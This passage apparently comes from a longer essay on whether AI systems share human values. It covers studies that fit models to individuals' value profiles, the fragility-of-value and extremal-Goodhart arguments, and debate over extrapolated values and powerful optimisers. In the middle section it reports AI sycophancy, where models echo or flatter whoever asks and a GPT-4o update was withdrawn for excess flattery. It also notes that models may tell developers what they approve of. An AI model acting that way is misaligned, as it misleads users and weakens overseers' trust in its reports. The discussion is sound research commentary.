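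The similarity scores in *Teaching Values to Machines* therefore describe all the characters a model played, taken together. They included a character devoted to benevolence, who might be quite close to Ruth, and one devoted to power, who would be nearly her opposite. Both contributed to the same human-like circle.

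## If a system is fitted to one person, does it share that person's values?

A language model that can play someone devoted to benevolence can presumably play Ruth too, given enough information about her. Researchers have tried to supply that information from people's answers to other questions, life stories, values questionnaires and ordinary conversation. A model fitted to Ruth this way might match her verdicts better than Tom does, but we still wouldn't know whether it shared her values or only had a good description of them.

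### Predicting answers from other answers

In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) converted 253 questions from the World Values Survey into plain statements, such as "I don't believe in life after death". This gave them about 242 statements for each of 93,279 people. A model read up to 200 of a person's statements and predicted how that person had answered 39 other questions. The researchers tested this on 800 people, with three different sets of 39 questions. The table gives the results for the simpler version of the task, in which similar answers count as one.

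| Method | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o, knowing nothing about the person | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o, knowing only demographic facts | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o, knowing 200 of the person's answers | 63.5% |
| The most common answer worldwide | 65.0% |
| The answer of the most similar person among 1,600 others | 65.7% |
| The answer of the most similar person among all the others | 69.8% |
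| A small Llama model trained on other people's answers | 74.7% |

Knowing 200 of a person's answers helped GPT-4o, but it would have done slightly better by always giving the most common answer worldwide. The most similar of 1,600 strangers also did better than GPT-4o. That stranger is a kind of human baseline, though a generous one, since a stranger picked at random would surely do worse.

The Llama model did better because it had learned which answers tend to go together. It could predict Ruth's view of religion from her view of divorce without taking a side on either. The models in the table date from 2024, so the percentages are out of date, but *When Synthetic Users Fail* reported similar problems in 2026.

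More information could even make GPT-4o worse. In the harder version of the task, which distinguished answers such as "very secure" from "quite secure", it was right 40.7% of the time with demographic facts alone and 35.6% with 200 answers. Du, Ye and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this problem in *ValueSim* by turning the list of answers into a life story. A model writes the story from up to 232 of a person's answers. Three separate prompts then have a model consider a new question in terms of the person's reasoning, feelings and habits, and a final step combines the conclusions.

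Du and colleagues tested the system on 100 survey respondents with four models. It guessed between 41% and 50% of answers correctly, depending on the model, compared with 19% by chance and 28% to 44% when the models read the raw answers. Most of the improvement came from the first hundred or so answers about a person. The story contributed less than we might expect. Removing it raised the average error from 0.264 to 0.304 for GPT-3.5, but only from 0.310 to 0.312 for Llama. The story contains no real information beyond the survey answers, and Du and colleagues warn that the model may invent details. They tested the system on answers they had held back, which included demographic facts as well as values. The sense of knowing Ruth that a reader might get from her story is not evidence that the story is accurate.

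### From a values profile to advice

When Ruth asks an AI system for advice, she might want a reply that gives weight to what she cares about, rather than a guess at her answer to a survey. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) tried to produce such replies from people's answers to the 57-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire. From 959 Americans who had completed it, they selected 152 whose profiles differed as much as possible. They also had a language model write 1,501 requests for advice in which values conflict.

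Nineteen values are too many to stress in one reply, so the system chooses two. It first rates how relevant each value $v$ is to the request, as 0, 0.5 or 1. It then multiplies this relevance $r_v$ by the person's centred score $u_v$:

$$s_v = u_v \times r_v$$

Suppose Ruth asks about her uncle, and her centred scores are +1.0 for being dependable, +0.6 for personal security, +0.4 for caring and −0.8 for not upsetting others. If security is only half relevant and the other three are fully relevant, multiplying each score by its relevance gives +1.0, +0.3, +0.4 and −0.8. The system will stress dependability and caring and play down the wish not to upset anyone. Ruth generally puts security above caring, but here it ranks lower because it is less relevant.

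Poole and Jahanbakhsh put these choices into effect in three ways. The first names the values in the model's instructions. The second, called activation steering, records how the network's internal activity differs between texts that express a value and texts that don't, then adds that difference to the activity while the model writes. The third trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each value and attaches the right ones for each request. GPT-4o-mini then rated how strongly each reply expressed each relevant value, and the researchers correlated these ratings with the person's own priorities.

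| What the model received | Rank correlation with the person's priorities |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.131 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.133 |
| The whole profile in words | 0.292 |
| Only the values chosen for the request | 0.372 |
| The chosen values and activation steering | 0.478 |
| The chosen values and adapters | 0.522 |

Choosing the relevant values worked better than supplying all nineteen, which fits the earlier finding that a long list can confuse a model. Demographic facts made almost no difference. The fit was worst for people who prioritized status, achievement or wealth. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the model's ordinary training had biased it toward cautious and kind responses, which made it harder to fit to these people.

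The correlations depend on an AI's ratings of the replies, so the researchers also asked people. They had 51 participants rate ordinary replies and replies that followed the instructions about values. Ratings for the chosen values rose from 4.44 to 4.62 on a six-point scale, a statistically significant difference but one that readers would hardly notice. Participants' ratings correlated moderately with GPT-4o-mini's, at 0.48. The researchers tested only the instructions, so that changes in style from further training wouldn't affect the ratings. The best result, 0.522, therefore has no comparable support from human readers. Another 52 people rated how well the replies were reasoned. Ordinary replies averaged 4.10 out of 5 and replies from the best method 3.88, so the fitting lowered the quality of the advice only slightly.

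### A month of conversation

Yun and colleagues had 20 people chat for about a month with Day, a chatbot that ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and presented itself as a friend. Its instructions didn't mention values. Afterwards, an AI model read each person's conversations and answered Schwartz's 57-question values questionnaire on that person's behalf.

The AI gave exactly the person's own answer 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. The inferred and self-reported values correlated at about 0.58. Some of this agreement may come from priorities that nearly everyone shares. By the rule for average profiles given earlier, if two people's profiles typically correlated at 0.34, a system that gave everyone the average profile would also score about 0.58. We should therefore compare the AI with such a system.

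Conversations also leave out some of a person's values. One participant had rated the security of his country 5 out of 6, but the AI gave it 2 because he had never mentioned it. A questionnaire avoids this error by asking about every value, although people may then describe the person they would like to be.

### Learning what resembles what

All these methods need a lot of information, and a machine that learns from Ruth's reactions could do harm before it has enough. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, give the example of a household robot that steals some candy. If its owner objects, the robot should infer that she would object to other thefts, without having to try them. It can do this only if it groups similar actions together in roughly the way she does.

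Wynn and colleagues measure this likeness, which they call representational alignment, by asking people and models how similar various actions are and correlating their answers. They then analyse a learner that predicts Ruth's verdict on a new action from her verdicts on similar ones. In the simplest case, it knows her scores $y_0$ and $y_1$ for two actions and is equally reminded of both by a third. Its prediction is

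$$\hat{y} = \frac{c\,(y_0 + y_1)}{\sigma^2 + p}$$

where $c$ is the similarity of the new action to the known ones, $p$ is the similarity of the known ones to each other, and $\sigma^2$ is the similarity of an action to itself. Suppose Ruth gives two spoken lies −3 and −2, with $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $p = 0.5$. If the machine sees silence at the uncle's bedside as fairly similar to these lies, with $c = 0.6$, it predicts −2. If it thinks silence has little to do with lying, with $c = 0.2$, it predicts about −0.7 and might advise her to keep quiet. The analysis shows that errors grow as the machine's similarities depart from the person's, and that mistakes about how new actions relate to old ones do the most damage.

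The researchers tested the idea with simulated learners that knew 50 actions only through similarity ratings. In each of 1,000 rounds, a learner chose one of ten actions and received a score based on people's judgements. Learners whose similarity ratings were more human-like learned faster and chose fewer harmful actions. This held for ten kinds of judgement, including judgements of honesty and fairness.

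Wynn and colleagues call representational alignment helpful but not sufficient for aligning values. In their formula, the information about whether lying is good or bad comes entirely from the scores, not the similarities. A machine with perfectly human similarities could therefore learn a swindler's values as quickly as Ruth's.

### Feeling understood

A person's impression of whether a machine shares their values can differ from the measured similarity. Poole and Jahanbakhsh chose not to ask users whether replies reflected their values, because users might judge other qualities of the reply instead.

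Yun and colleagues asked participants to read four AI personas' answers to questions about wealth, community and personal matters, and to rate how much each persona sounded like them. Participants didn't know what each persona was based on. Converted from six points to a scale from 0% to 100%, the ratings were 77% for the persona based on the participant's conversations, 73% for the one based on their questionnaire, 51% for the one based on random values and 35% for the one based on the opposite of their views.

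Participants could tell the fitted personas from the others, but the random one still scored halfway up the scale. They found it generic and agreeable, and one said its answers could cover any kind of value. Another gave top marks to both his own persona and its opposite on the same question because he partly agreed with each. The ratings also reflected how the personas phrased their opinions, so familiar wording could raise the score of an opinion the participant didn't hold.

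Explanations can have a stronger effect. The AI had missed one man's concern for national security, but after reading its reasoning, he began to doubt his own answer. If he had changed it, measured similarity would have risen because he had moved towards the AI. A study that fits a system to Ruth should therefore record her profile before she sees the system's account of it.

At the end of the study, 65% of participants agreed that AI can understand human values, but only 35% agreed that it can have them. Many participants evidently distinguished between an AI understanding their values and sharing them.

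Felt similarity matters partly because it is correlated with trust. In an early experiment, reported in *More Similar Values, More Trust?* (2021), Siddharth Mehrotra, Catholijn Jonker and Myrthe Tielman had 89 people work with five simulated agents, which advised them on what to do when entering a building to save a hostage. The researchers designed the agents to differ in how closely their values matched each participant's. People gave higher trust ratings to the agents whose values they rated as more similar to their own. Trust could also increase felt similarity, since we may assume that someone we trust thinks as we do.

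Until recently, researchers made up their own questions about such impressions. Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, developed a common set. They collected 1,429 items from earlier questionnaires and cut them to 106 with the help of experts. They then had 607 people rate these items after seeing an AI system at work, such as a self-driving car or a robot that cares for a patient. An analysis of 518 usable responses found two components, and a new sample of 259 people confirmed them. The final scale has 13 items:

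- Value understanding has eight items, such as whether the system "can put itself in my shoes".
- Value manifestation has five items about what the system does, such as whether it led the user away from what she wanted. Agreement with these items lowers the score.

The understanding score correlated with trust at 0.60 and the manifestation score at 0.64. The scale has no questions about the user's own values, so it measures only the user's impression that a system fits them. Plain mistakes also affect the scores. In one comparison, a travel assistant planned a cheap trip to London, while another version chose London, Ontario, by mistake and ignored the budget. The second version's manifestation score was almost one standard deviation lower, and its understanding score about half a standard deviation lower. Ignoring the budget arguably relates to what the user cares about, but confusing two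 cities does not. A system that shares a person's values might therefore score badly because of factual mistakes.

Hegemann and colleagues suggest that developers could one day use the scale to train AI systems. They warn that a system trained to raise its score might learn only to appear understanding, so they recommend combining the scale with measures of behaviour.

### A system that agrees with everyone

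In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering and agreeable. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the influence of the signal that had kept flattery in check.

An agreeable system, one that echoes whoever is asking, can score as very similar to two people who disagree with each other. Suppose we pick only yes-or-no questions on which Ruth and Tom disagree. An agent with settled answers that agrees with Ruth on 80% of them must agree with Tom on the other 20%, and the two figures always add up to 100%. An agreeable system can agree with Ruth on all of them when she asks and with Tom on all of them when he does, for a total of 200%. It would be nearer to each of them than any other person is, so the human baseline $B$ would be zero for both. We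 can detect this only by having different people ask the questions.

In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models accounts of moral conflicts from each side's point of view. In 48% of cases, the models told each side that it wasn't in the wrong, so their verdicts in those cases are weak evidence of which side their own values would favour. People who hear only one side may also sympathise too readily, so a fair comparison would give people the same pairs of stories.

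People seem to like it when a model agrees with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues reported experiments with 1,604 people. Participants who received agreeable replies trusted the model more and became more convinced that they were right. Felt similarity can therefore be high because the model has adopted the user's position for one conversation.

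Newer studies of fitting show how easily researchers can deliberately make one model speak for people with different values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used the same Llama model to write for 152 people with sharply different priorities. Yun and colleagues tested several personas, including one that spoke for each participant and one that spoke for that person's opposite. If speaking for someone were enough to share that person's values, these models would have held many incompatible sets of values at once.

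### When would serving Ruth amount to sharing her values?

Someone could reply that this sets the standard too high. On an account of valuing like Dennett's, a machine disposed to act on Ruth's values in every situation, for as long as it runs, shares those values, wherever the disposition came from. We don't say that a daughter who got her honesty from her mother is only imitating her.

The reply is good, but it depends on the disposition being stable. A model with Ruth's profile in its instructions will follow Tom's as soon as someone replaces hers with his. Activation steering ends when the researcher stops adding the signal. Adapters are more lasting, but Poole and Jahanbakhsh trained one for each value and selected them according to the user's profile, so their system would also serve Tom if someone loaded his. The case for shared values would be stronger for a copy with Ruth's adapters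 permanently attached. Even then, the researchers' trouble with status and wealth suggests that a model's earlier tendencies partly survive the fitting.

We also need to know what the disposition is directed at. A daughter who learned honesty from her mother will remain honest when her mother is away, and she may object if her mother starts to lie. A machine could instead be disposed to do whatever Ruth wants, like the adviser who is loyal to Francis. It would be honest only as long as she was. The two dispositions lead to the same behaviour in ordinary use but to different behaviour in other situations.

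| Situation | Echoes whoever asks | Does what Ruth wants | Holds honesty as a value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth asks whether to tell her uncle | Recommends candour | Recommends candour | Recommends candour |
| A stranger who prefers comforting lies asks the same about his own uncle | Recommends a lie | Recommends candour, if Ruth would | Recommends candour |
| Ruth changes her mind about honesty and asks for help with a deception | Helps | Helps | Objects, even if it then obeys |

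Researchers could base an experiment on the table by training separate copies of one model on the verdicts of, say, 50 people, half of whom put honesty first and half of whom care little about it. The training would change the copies' weights, and the instructions would contain no profile of the person. After checking that each copy could predict its own person's verdicts, the researchers would have strangers give all the copies the same work in a simulated office, with opportunities to deceive customers for profit. If the copies fitted to people who put honesty first behaved no more honestly than the others, the training had taught them only to predict a particular person's verdicts.

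If the copies did behave more honestly, the researchers could then tell each copy that its person had changed her mind about honesty. A copy that held the value would resist deception more than one that was merely loyal. A copy could also object and still obey, just as Ruth can help a friend with a plan she disapproves of. The researchers should therefore record objections as well as actions. They should also give the 50 people the same tasks, because people also give in to whoever is paying them.

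The studies of fitting described above cover only the first row of the table, where all three kinds of machine give Ruth the same advice.

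## Would the similarity survive reflection?

A comparison between Ruth and a machine captures what she values when she answers the questions, but her values may change. Suppose she spent ten years talking to hospice nurses, reading moral philosophy and noticing the small lies she tells her friends. She might decide that candour with the dying is sometimes cruel, or believe in it more firmly. Her extrapolated values are the values she would have after learning more, thinking longer and resolving her inconsistencies. A machine could go through a similar process, and its values might end up much less similar to Ruth's than they were at the start, or much more similar.

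Two agents can match on every question in a questionnaire and still have values that would diverge if followed further, because questionnaires mostly cover familiar cases. Joe Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. All the trains follow the same route between Balboa Park and West Oakland, but after that the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, moral systems agree about stealing from the poor and giving to charity because people fitted them to the same familiar cases. Alexander thinks they would recommend wildly different things if we followed them far enough. Utilitarianism might have us fill the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious morality might have us sing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

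Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed in 2004 that a very powerful AI system should act on what people would want after this kind of improvement. He called this "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), where "coherent" refers to the hope that different people's extrapolated wishes would largely agree. He also thinks a powerful system with nearly the right values could still be disastrous.

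### The fragility of value

Yudkowsky argues that value is fragile, meaning that a world optimised for slightly wrong values would be worth little by the right ones. A machine with all our values except a dislike of boredom might replay one excellent experience for ever. One that didn't value contact with reality might put everyone into devices that generate pleasant illusions, and one that didn't value consciousness might build a flourishing civilisation that nobody experiences. Yudkowsky also imagines an exact definition of worthwhile happiness that takes up 1,000 bytes. He argues that if someone began to alter the definition, the worth of what an AI system produced by following it would fall rapidly.

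Katja Grace objects that these are unusual examples of "slightly different" values, because each removes something important. We could call human faces fragile for the same reason, since a face without a nose doesn't look human. But AI systems that learn to produce pictures of faces rarely leave out the nose. A model that learned its values from human writing might likewise make only small errors everywhere. However, the systems that produce faces imitate typical ones, whereas Yudkowsky worries about a system that searches for the highest possible score, which could lead it to something very untypical.

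Carlsmith says the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for fragility is "extremal Goodhart", a variant of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop being useful once people optimise for it. Let $U$ be the right values and $V$ the slightly wrong ones. Among familiar outcomes, those that score high on $V$ also tend to score high on $U$. A powerful optimiser searches a far larger set of outcomes, where a high score on $V$ no longer tends to come with a high score on $U$. The outcome with the highest $V$ is then no better by $U$ than one chosen at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth almost nothing to us.

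The argument depends on the connection breaking down, because imperfect agreement alone is not enough. Suppose that $U$ and $V$ follow bell curves over all possible outcomes and have the same correlation $\rho$ everywhere. In standard units, the expected value of $U$ for an outcome with $V = v$ is

$$E[U \mid V = v] = \rho v$$

If $\rho$ is 0.9, a machine that picks the best of a million outcomes by $V$ will on average achieve 90% of the improvement it would have achieved by using $U$. The loss is much larger if $U$ and $V$ agree in most places but differ greatly in a few, as with the Mirage reward function that Gleave and colleagues designed. Carlsmith accepts that the argument isn't airtight and that its defenders need to say much more about when and why the correlation breaks down.

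### Ten units and two goods

The loss also depends on how a person's values combine. Suppose a machine divides ten units of resources between pleasant experiences, $x$, and keeping people in touch with the truth, $y$. It values only $x$, so it chooses $x = 10$ and $y = 0$.

Tom values $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$. Each good is worth having without the other, though each extra unit adds less value than the last. His best division is five units of each, which is worth $2\sqrt{5} \approx 4.47$. The machine's choice is worth $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$ to him, so he loses 29% of the attainable value.

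Ruth values $x \times y$. Pleasure that depends on illusion is worthless to her, and so is truth in a life without pleasure. Her best division is also five of each, which is worth 25. The machine's choice is worth $10 \times 0 = 0$ to her.

In calculating these percentages, we assume that a world with neither good has a value of zero, and that it makes sense to say one outcome is twice as good as another. We can avoid the second assumption by asking how many units, divided in the best way, would be as good as the machine's choice. The answer is five for Tom and zero for Ruth, so the machine has in effect wasted half the resources by Tom's values and all of them by Ruth's.

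The machine's power matters too. Suppose that the resources are already evenly divided and the machine can move only some of them.

| Units the machine can move | Resulting division | Tom's loss | Ruth's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 and 4 | 0.5% | 4% |
| 3 | 8 and 2 | 5% | 36% |
| 5 | 10 and 0 | 29% | 100% |

A weak AI system with the wrong values does little harm, so its behaviour while it is weak is poor evidence of how much harm it could do if it became more powerful.

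The machine could value both goods and still choose only one. Suppose it values $0.51x + 0.49y$. If we asked it how important each good was, it would give them almost equal weight, as Ruth and Tom do. But it would still put all ten units into $x$, because each unit there is worth slightly more to it, however many it already has. A machine that values $x^{0.6}y^{0.4}$ has less accurate weights but combines the goods in much the same way as Ruth. It would choose six units of $x$ and four of $y$, which is only 4% worse for her.

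In this example, a mistake about how the values combine can be disastrous, while getting their weights somewhat wrong does little harm. Schwartz's questionnaire measures how important people consider each value, but it doesn't test whether plenty of one can make up for having none of another. A close match between two value profiles is therefore compatible with either little harm or disaster.

### Are other people's values good enough?

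Carlsmith asks what follows if we apply the argument for fragility to people. We can set out the argument in four steps:

1. Some agent will shape the future by extremely strong optimisation. Carlsmith attributes this assumption to Yudkowsky, who makes exceptions for the destruction of civilisation and for very active coordination.
2. Strong optimisation for slightly wrong values produces a world of little worth by the right ones.
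3. People's values differ at least slightly, and would still differ after reflection.
4. Therefore, if Tom had unlimited power and optimised the world for his values, the result could be almost worthless by Ruth's.

Writers on AI call a machine with such alien goals a "paperclipper", after an imaginary one that turns everything into paperclips. The conclusion is that people's goals may be just as alien to one another.

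In support of the third step, Carlsmith mentions friends who would accept a life of pleasant illusions or endlessly repeated bliss, outcomes Yudkowsky considers ruinous. He also compares classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, with negative utilitarians, who want only to minimise suffering. The two groups read the same blogs and think in similar ways, but with unlimited power the first would seek universal bliss and the second might seek an empty universe. Even classical utilitarians might split over slightly different ideas of the best pleasure. Many people also have agent-relative values, such as wanting status for themselves or a good life for their own families.

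Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares expects the first AI minds to be a mess of interconnected parts, whose final goals will depend on exactly how they resolve their internal tensions. Carlsmith replies that human minds seem to be like this too. People start out more alike than a person and a machine do, but that may not be enough for them to converge on reflection. Carlsmith calls the idea that they would a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

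The same reasoning applies to Ruth's future self. Her values might change slightly if she read a book, fell in love or had indigestion, so she couldn't trust her future self with unlimited power either. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks a great many people would create a much better future than one full of paperclips, and says he would give up a lot to have a universe full of bliss instead. But he argues that anyone who finds the conclusion absurd has to reject or qualify one of the steps leading to it. If a step fails for people, we should also ask whether it fails for machines.

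The ten-unit example shows one way the second step can fail. Ruth and Tom combine the two goods differently and disagree sharply about how bad the machine's choice is, but both would choose five of each. A difference in values is ruinous only if it leads to a different choice and that choice leaves out something essential.

### Replies to Carlsmith

*I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, a comment on the essay at the forum LessWrong, challenges the idea that each person has true values that others could get slightly wrong. To work out Ruth's values, we have to make choices, such as what to do when she says different things at different times. If there is no exact target, no machine can hit it, but it also makes less sense to say that everything depends on an exact hit. Someone who agreed with the comment recommended studying human values as scientists study other subjects, and not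 relying on any theory of them outside the conditions in which researchers have tested it. In practice, this would mean rejecting the first step by not optimising so hard.

Other commenters pointed out that many people's values refer to what other people want. If Tom cares whether Ruth gets what she wants, even his ideal world must contain much of what she values. One commenter used this to answer the claim that two people's values diverge at the extremes, arguing that they can't if this kind of concern ties them together. He thought it plausible, though not obvious, that such concern would survive reflection in the right person. This seems to be a good reply for people who are kind and remain so, but not for those who aren't. It also applies to any machine that cares about what people want.

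Even purely selfish agents can sometimes agree on what to build. In another commenter's example, everyone wants plenty of tasty food and nobody minds if others starve. They would be paperclippers to one another, yet they could all support a machine that fed everyone. Each person's values have to be included, but they don't have to be in control. The example works because each person can eat only so much, and it would fail if each wanted all the food in the universe.

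Another reply is that moral theories may exaggerate how far people would diverge. Ruth's explicit theory may be mostly a justification for instincts she shares with Tom, and she might change it if she became powerful and it recommended something appalling. People who disagree about whether to endanger one life to save ten might also act more alike if they regularly had to make such decisions as leaders. The commenter thought this would make AI systems more of a special case, presumably because they may not share people's instincts.

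One commenter questioned whether powerful agents with different values threaten Ruth simply by shrinking her share of power. Population growth shrinks it too, but she probably wouldn't be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion, because a larger population brings more trade and invention. The commenter thought the same would hold for a world with 80 billion human-level agents, 90% of them AIs, provided that the AIs weren't warlike or united against people.

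Another person answered that this works only because most people care about one another to some extent and follow rules when nobody is looking, and that a population that was 90% ruthless would be a catastrophe. The first commenter thought laws and trade would keep even selfish people in line. They were discussing a world where no single agent can overpower the rest, so neither reply shows what would happen if one could.

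Some commenters were as pessimistic about people as Carlsmith's argument suggests. One considered an average person's extrapolated values worthless, like a paperclipper's. His example was a newspaper story about a British lottery winner who had spent a fortune on drugs and parties. Others replied that newspapers don't choose typical people, and that this man had also given his mother, aunt and sister a million pounds each. The case is weak evidence either way, because sudden wealth gives someone new options without the learning and thinking that extrapolation is supposed to include.

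Reflection might depend on other people. One commenter would not trust even his present self with unlimited power, because power corrupts, and he doubted that he could make moral progress except among equals. A machine that became powerful very quickly would have no equals to argue with, and neither would Ruth in its place.

Carlsmith concludes that much of the problem comes from imagining any agent with complete power. People have never had identical values, and they live together partly because laws and rivals prevent anyone from imposing a personal ideal on everyone else. He warns that such checks aren't enough to make us safe, since a balance of power among AI systems that are all indifferent to people could still leave no place for us. Values therefore still matter, but the values of an AI system that has to live alongside others can safely differ more from Ruth's than the values of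 one that rules them.

### Claude 3 Opus and the median human

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Evan Hubinger wrote that choosing between the extrapolated values of Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, and those of a median human would be "a pretty close call". He said he would probably pick Claude, depending on the details. Hubinger works at Anthropic, which developed the model.

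This is an informal estimate of the human baseline for extrapolated values, not a measurement. If Claude's extrapolated values are as good as the median person's by Hubinger's standards, about half of people's are better than Claude's and half are worse. Nobody has a procedure for extrapolating the values of Claude or of a person.

One commenter estimated that Claude 3 Opus had covered no more than "one millionth" of the distance to a median human. He expected the network that plays the character of Claude to have strange preferences of its own. He thought that, with unlimited options, none of these would lead to the same result as the corresponding part of a person who ended up with complicated and humane values. He referred readers to longer writings on Goodhart's law and the dangers of AI for the reasons.

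Hubinger replied that the answer depends on how the extrapolation works. He was thinking of extrapolating one individual rather than a group, and making that individual more intelligent in the process. The answer also depends on what happens if the individual defers to someone else. He expected Claude to defer to a reasonable extrapolation of what people want, which was a large part of why he might choose Claude.

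Another commenter objected that a rock with "just ask Evan" written on it would then do even better than Claude. Hubinger accepted that, if a rock can have extrapolated values at all, this rock's would be to ask him. Like the machine that does what Ruth wants, the rock defers to someone without sharing that person's other values. Deference may be enough for someone choosing a machine to put in charge, but it doesn't show how similar the machine's values are to a person's.

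The commenter who had answered "one millionth" also considered a very generous extrapolation procedure that could gather information from the outside world. He thought that this procedure would give the same result for Claude 3 Opus as for humanity if we added about 30 bits of information, meaning roughly "go and do what humanity would want". Thirty bits are enough to pick one instruction out of about a billion. For GPT-2, a much more primitive model from 2019, he thought 31 bits would be enough. Since the two models differ by only one bit, on this view a good result would come almost entirely from the procedure, and we would learn little about Claude from it.

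Mitch Porter imagined putting a human mind and an AI system through the same extrapolation procedure, and asked how much the AI system would have to be changed at the start for both to end in the same place. He said optimists about current models have noticed that the models express plausible values and reason about them much as people do. A critic could reply that human values come from a poorly understood process involving evolution, upbringing and culture. A proper extrapolation would need to start from that process, but a model may have learned only to imitate the values that process produces. Extrapolation might then bring out hidden dispositions unrelated to the character we see.

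Porter thinks a lot depends on whether the extrapolation process uses behaviour or what underlies it. If it uses behaviour, a leading model and a person might end up with the same values. This helps explain how Hubinger and his critic could reach such different answers. It also shows why similarity scores for current systems can't settle their dispute, since those scores describe behaviour, mostly in familiar situations.

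We have some evidence about people that we lack about machines. Another commenter noted that people know from their own experience and from brain science that other people probably feel love and pain much as they do. People who are much cleverer or kinder than average don't usually want terrible things. This is reassuring about modest improvements in a person, but it can't show what would happen after improvements far beyond anything people have experienced. For models, we have little evidence about even modest improvements.

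Someone else wanted the two paths to lead to compatible results rather than identical ones, so that people and AI systems could live in the same universe and the AI systems could explain their conduct without manipulating anyone. He hoped they might also care about things we can't comprehend, just as a being that cared only about spreading its genes couldn't comprehend music. He thought reflection could lead to several different ideal agents, and that he would be happy to share a galaxy with more than one of them. By this standard, a machine could be quite unlike Ruth and still be good for her, as long as it left room for what she valued.

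### Human and machine successors

The comparison with a median human leaves out future people. Carlsmith reports that the economist Robin Hanson criticises those who fear AI systems with different values, on the grounds that future people will probably have different values too. Ruth might be dismayed by her descendants in a thousand years, just as an ancient Athenian might be dismayed by her. A fair comparison would therefore also test whether the machine's extrapolated values are closer to Ruth's than those of the people who would otherwise succeed her.

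In his essay, Carlsmith asked whether a world of many competing AI systems would still contain any people. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum compared him to a Neanderthal wondering whether his kind would survive. The Neanderthals are gone, but the commenter didn't consider this significant evidence that the world had become less valuable. He thought it mattered more whether there were still beings who wanted to increase welfare and were able to. People are the only intelligent beings who do this now, but he thought AI systems might join them within a few decades.

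This reply is convincing if, after reflection, Ruth would value welfare in general, whoever enjoys it. If she would care that her own family or species continues, no amount of welfare among machines would make up for its loss. She might also doubt that the machines felt anything, and if they didn't, there would be no welfare to count. Neither she nor the commenter can be sure what she would value after reflection.

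Ruth's grandchildren have an advantage over a machine as her successors because they will argue with her, inherit some of her habits and have bodies that react to pain and loneliness much as hers does. This limits how quickly they are likely to move away from her values, though it doesn't guarantee that they will share them. Developers can give a machine new dispositions in a few weeks of training, which could bring it closer to Ruth or take it further away.

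### Do fully rational agents converge?

Philosophers have long argued about whether reflection would lead everyone to the same values. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that what we have reason to do is what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and has made their desires as coherent as possible. Smith thought that all fully rational people would want the same things done in the same circumstances. He noted that we argue about reasons as though there were a common answer, and that arguments have brought people closer together on some moral questions. He accepted that if fully rational people would not converge in this way, there would be no reasons of this kind.

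David Sobel replied in 1999 that Smith had not given good grounds to expect convergence. Ruth and Tom could correct every factual and logical mistake and still want different things, because they started with different desires. Sobel had already raised a problem for extrapolation itself in 1994. To compare all the lives she might lead, an ideally informed Ruth would have to know what each is like. But some lives feel the way they do partly because the person living them doesn't know about the others, so one person may be unable to grasp them all at once.

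In 2009, Sharon Street went further and defended the possibility of agents who are perfectly coherent but very strange. One, from Derek Parfit, cares about his own suffering except when it will happen on a future Tuesday. Another is an ideally coherent Caligula, who wants only to make others suffer. We would find these agents horrifying or baffling, but on Street's view they need not be making any mistake by their own standards. The values an agent ends up with depend on where it starts, so coherence alone does not determine them.

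Yudkowsky takes a similar view of machines. Carlsmith quotes him as saying that reality corrects a mind's false beliefs but does not correct its goals in the same way, so there are "multiple reflectively coherent fixpoints", meaning that many different sets of values could each survive an agent's own scrutiny.

If Smith is right, a machine that reasons well enough should converge with Ruth, which would be good news about any fully rational machine. If Street is right, reasoning alone won't bring either Tom or the machine closer to her. Anyone who thinks that people would converge but machines wouldn't must also claim that people's starting points are similar enough to keep their values close together after reflection. One of Carlsmith's readers took Yudkowsky to mean that people build their morality from common pieces by common methods, and so reach a fairly small part of the space of possible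 goals. Even then, the reader wouldn't expect to be happy in a world that a psychopath rated highly after reflection.

The kind of convergence Smith describes might not prevent conflict either. If fully rational agents all agreed that everyone should put their own family first, they could still end up on opposite sides, as Francis and Charles did when each wanted Milan for himself.

### What evidence could bear on it now?

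No experiment can carry out the full extrapolation, but researchers can study small steps towards it, for example by asking models how they would want to change. *Is Friendly AI an Attractor?*, a forum post from December 2025, describes a test of 22 models from five companies. All of them rejected clearly harmful changes to themselves, such as becoming deceptive or hostile. The post also used correlations to measure how strongly each model preferred changes towards alignment with people. The correlations were between 0.62 and 0.72 for Anthropic's models but only 0.037 for Grok 4.1, which is indistinguishable from zero.

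If any capable model naturally ended up with good values, the companies' models should not have differed so much. The post therefore concludes that alignment is something developers aim at in training rather than something models would find by themselves. The evidence only partly supports this. The test relied on what models said about themselves, and a model may just have learned which answers its developer approved of. Choosing one change also differs from reflecting at length. A Grok model that thought about the question for longer might have moved towards the others or away from them.

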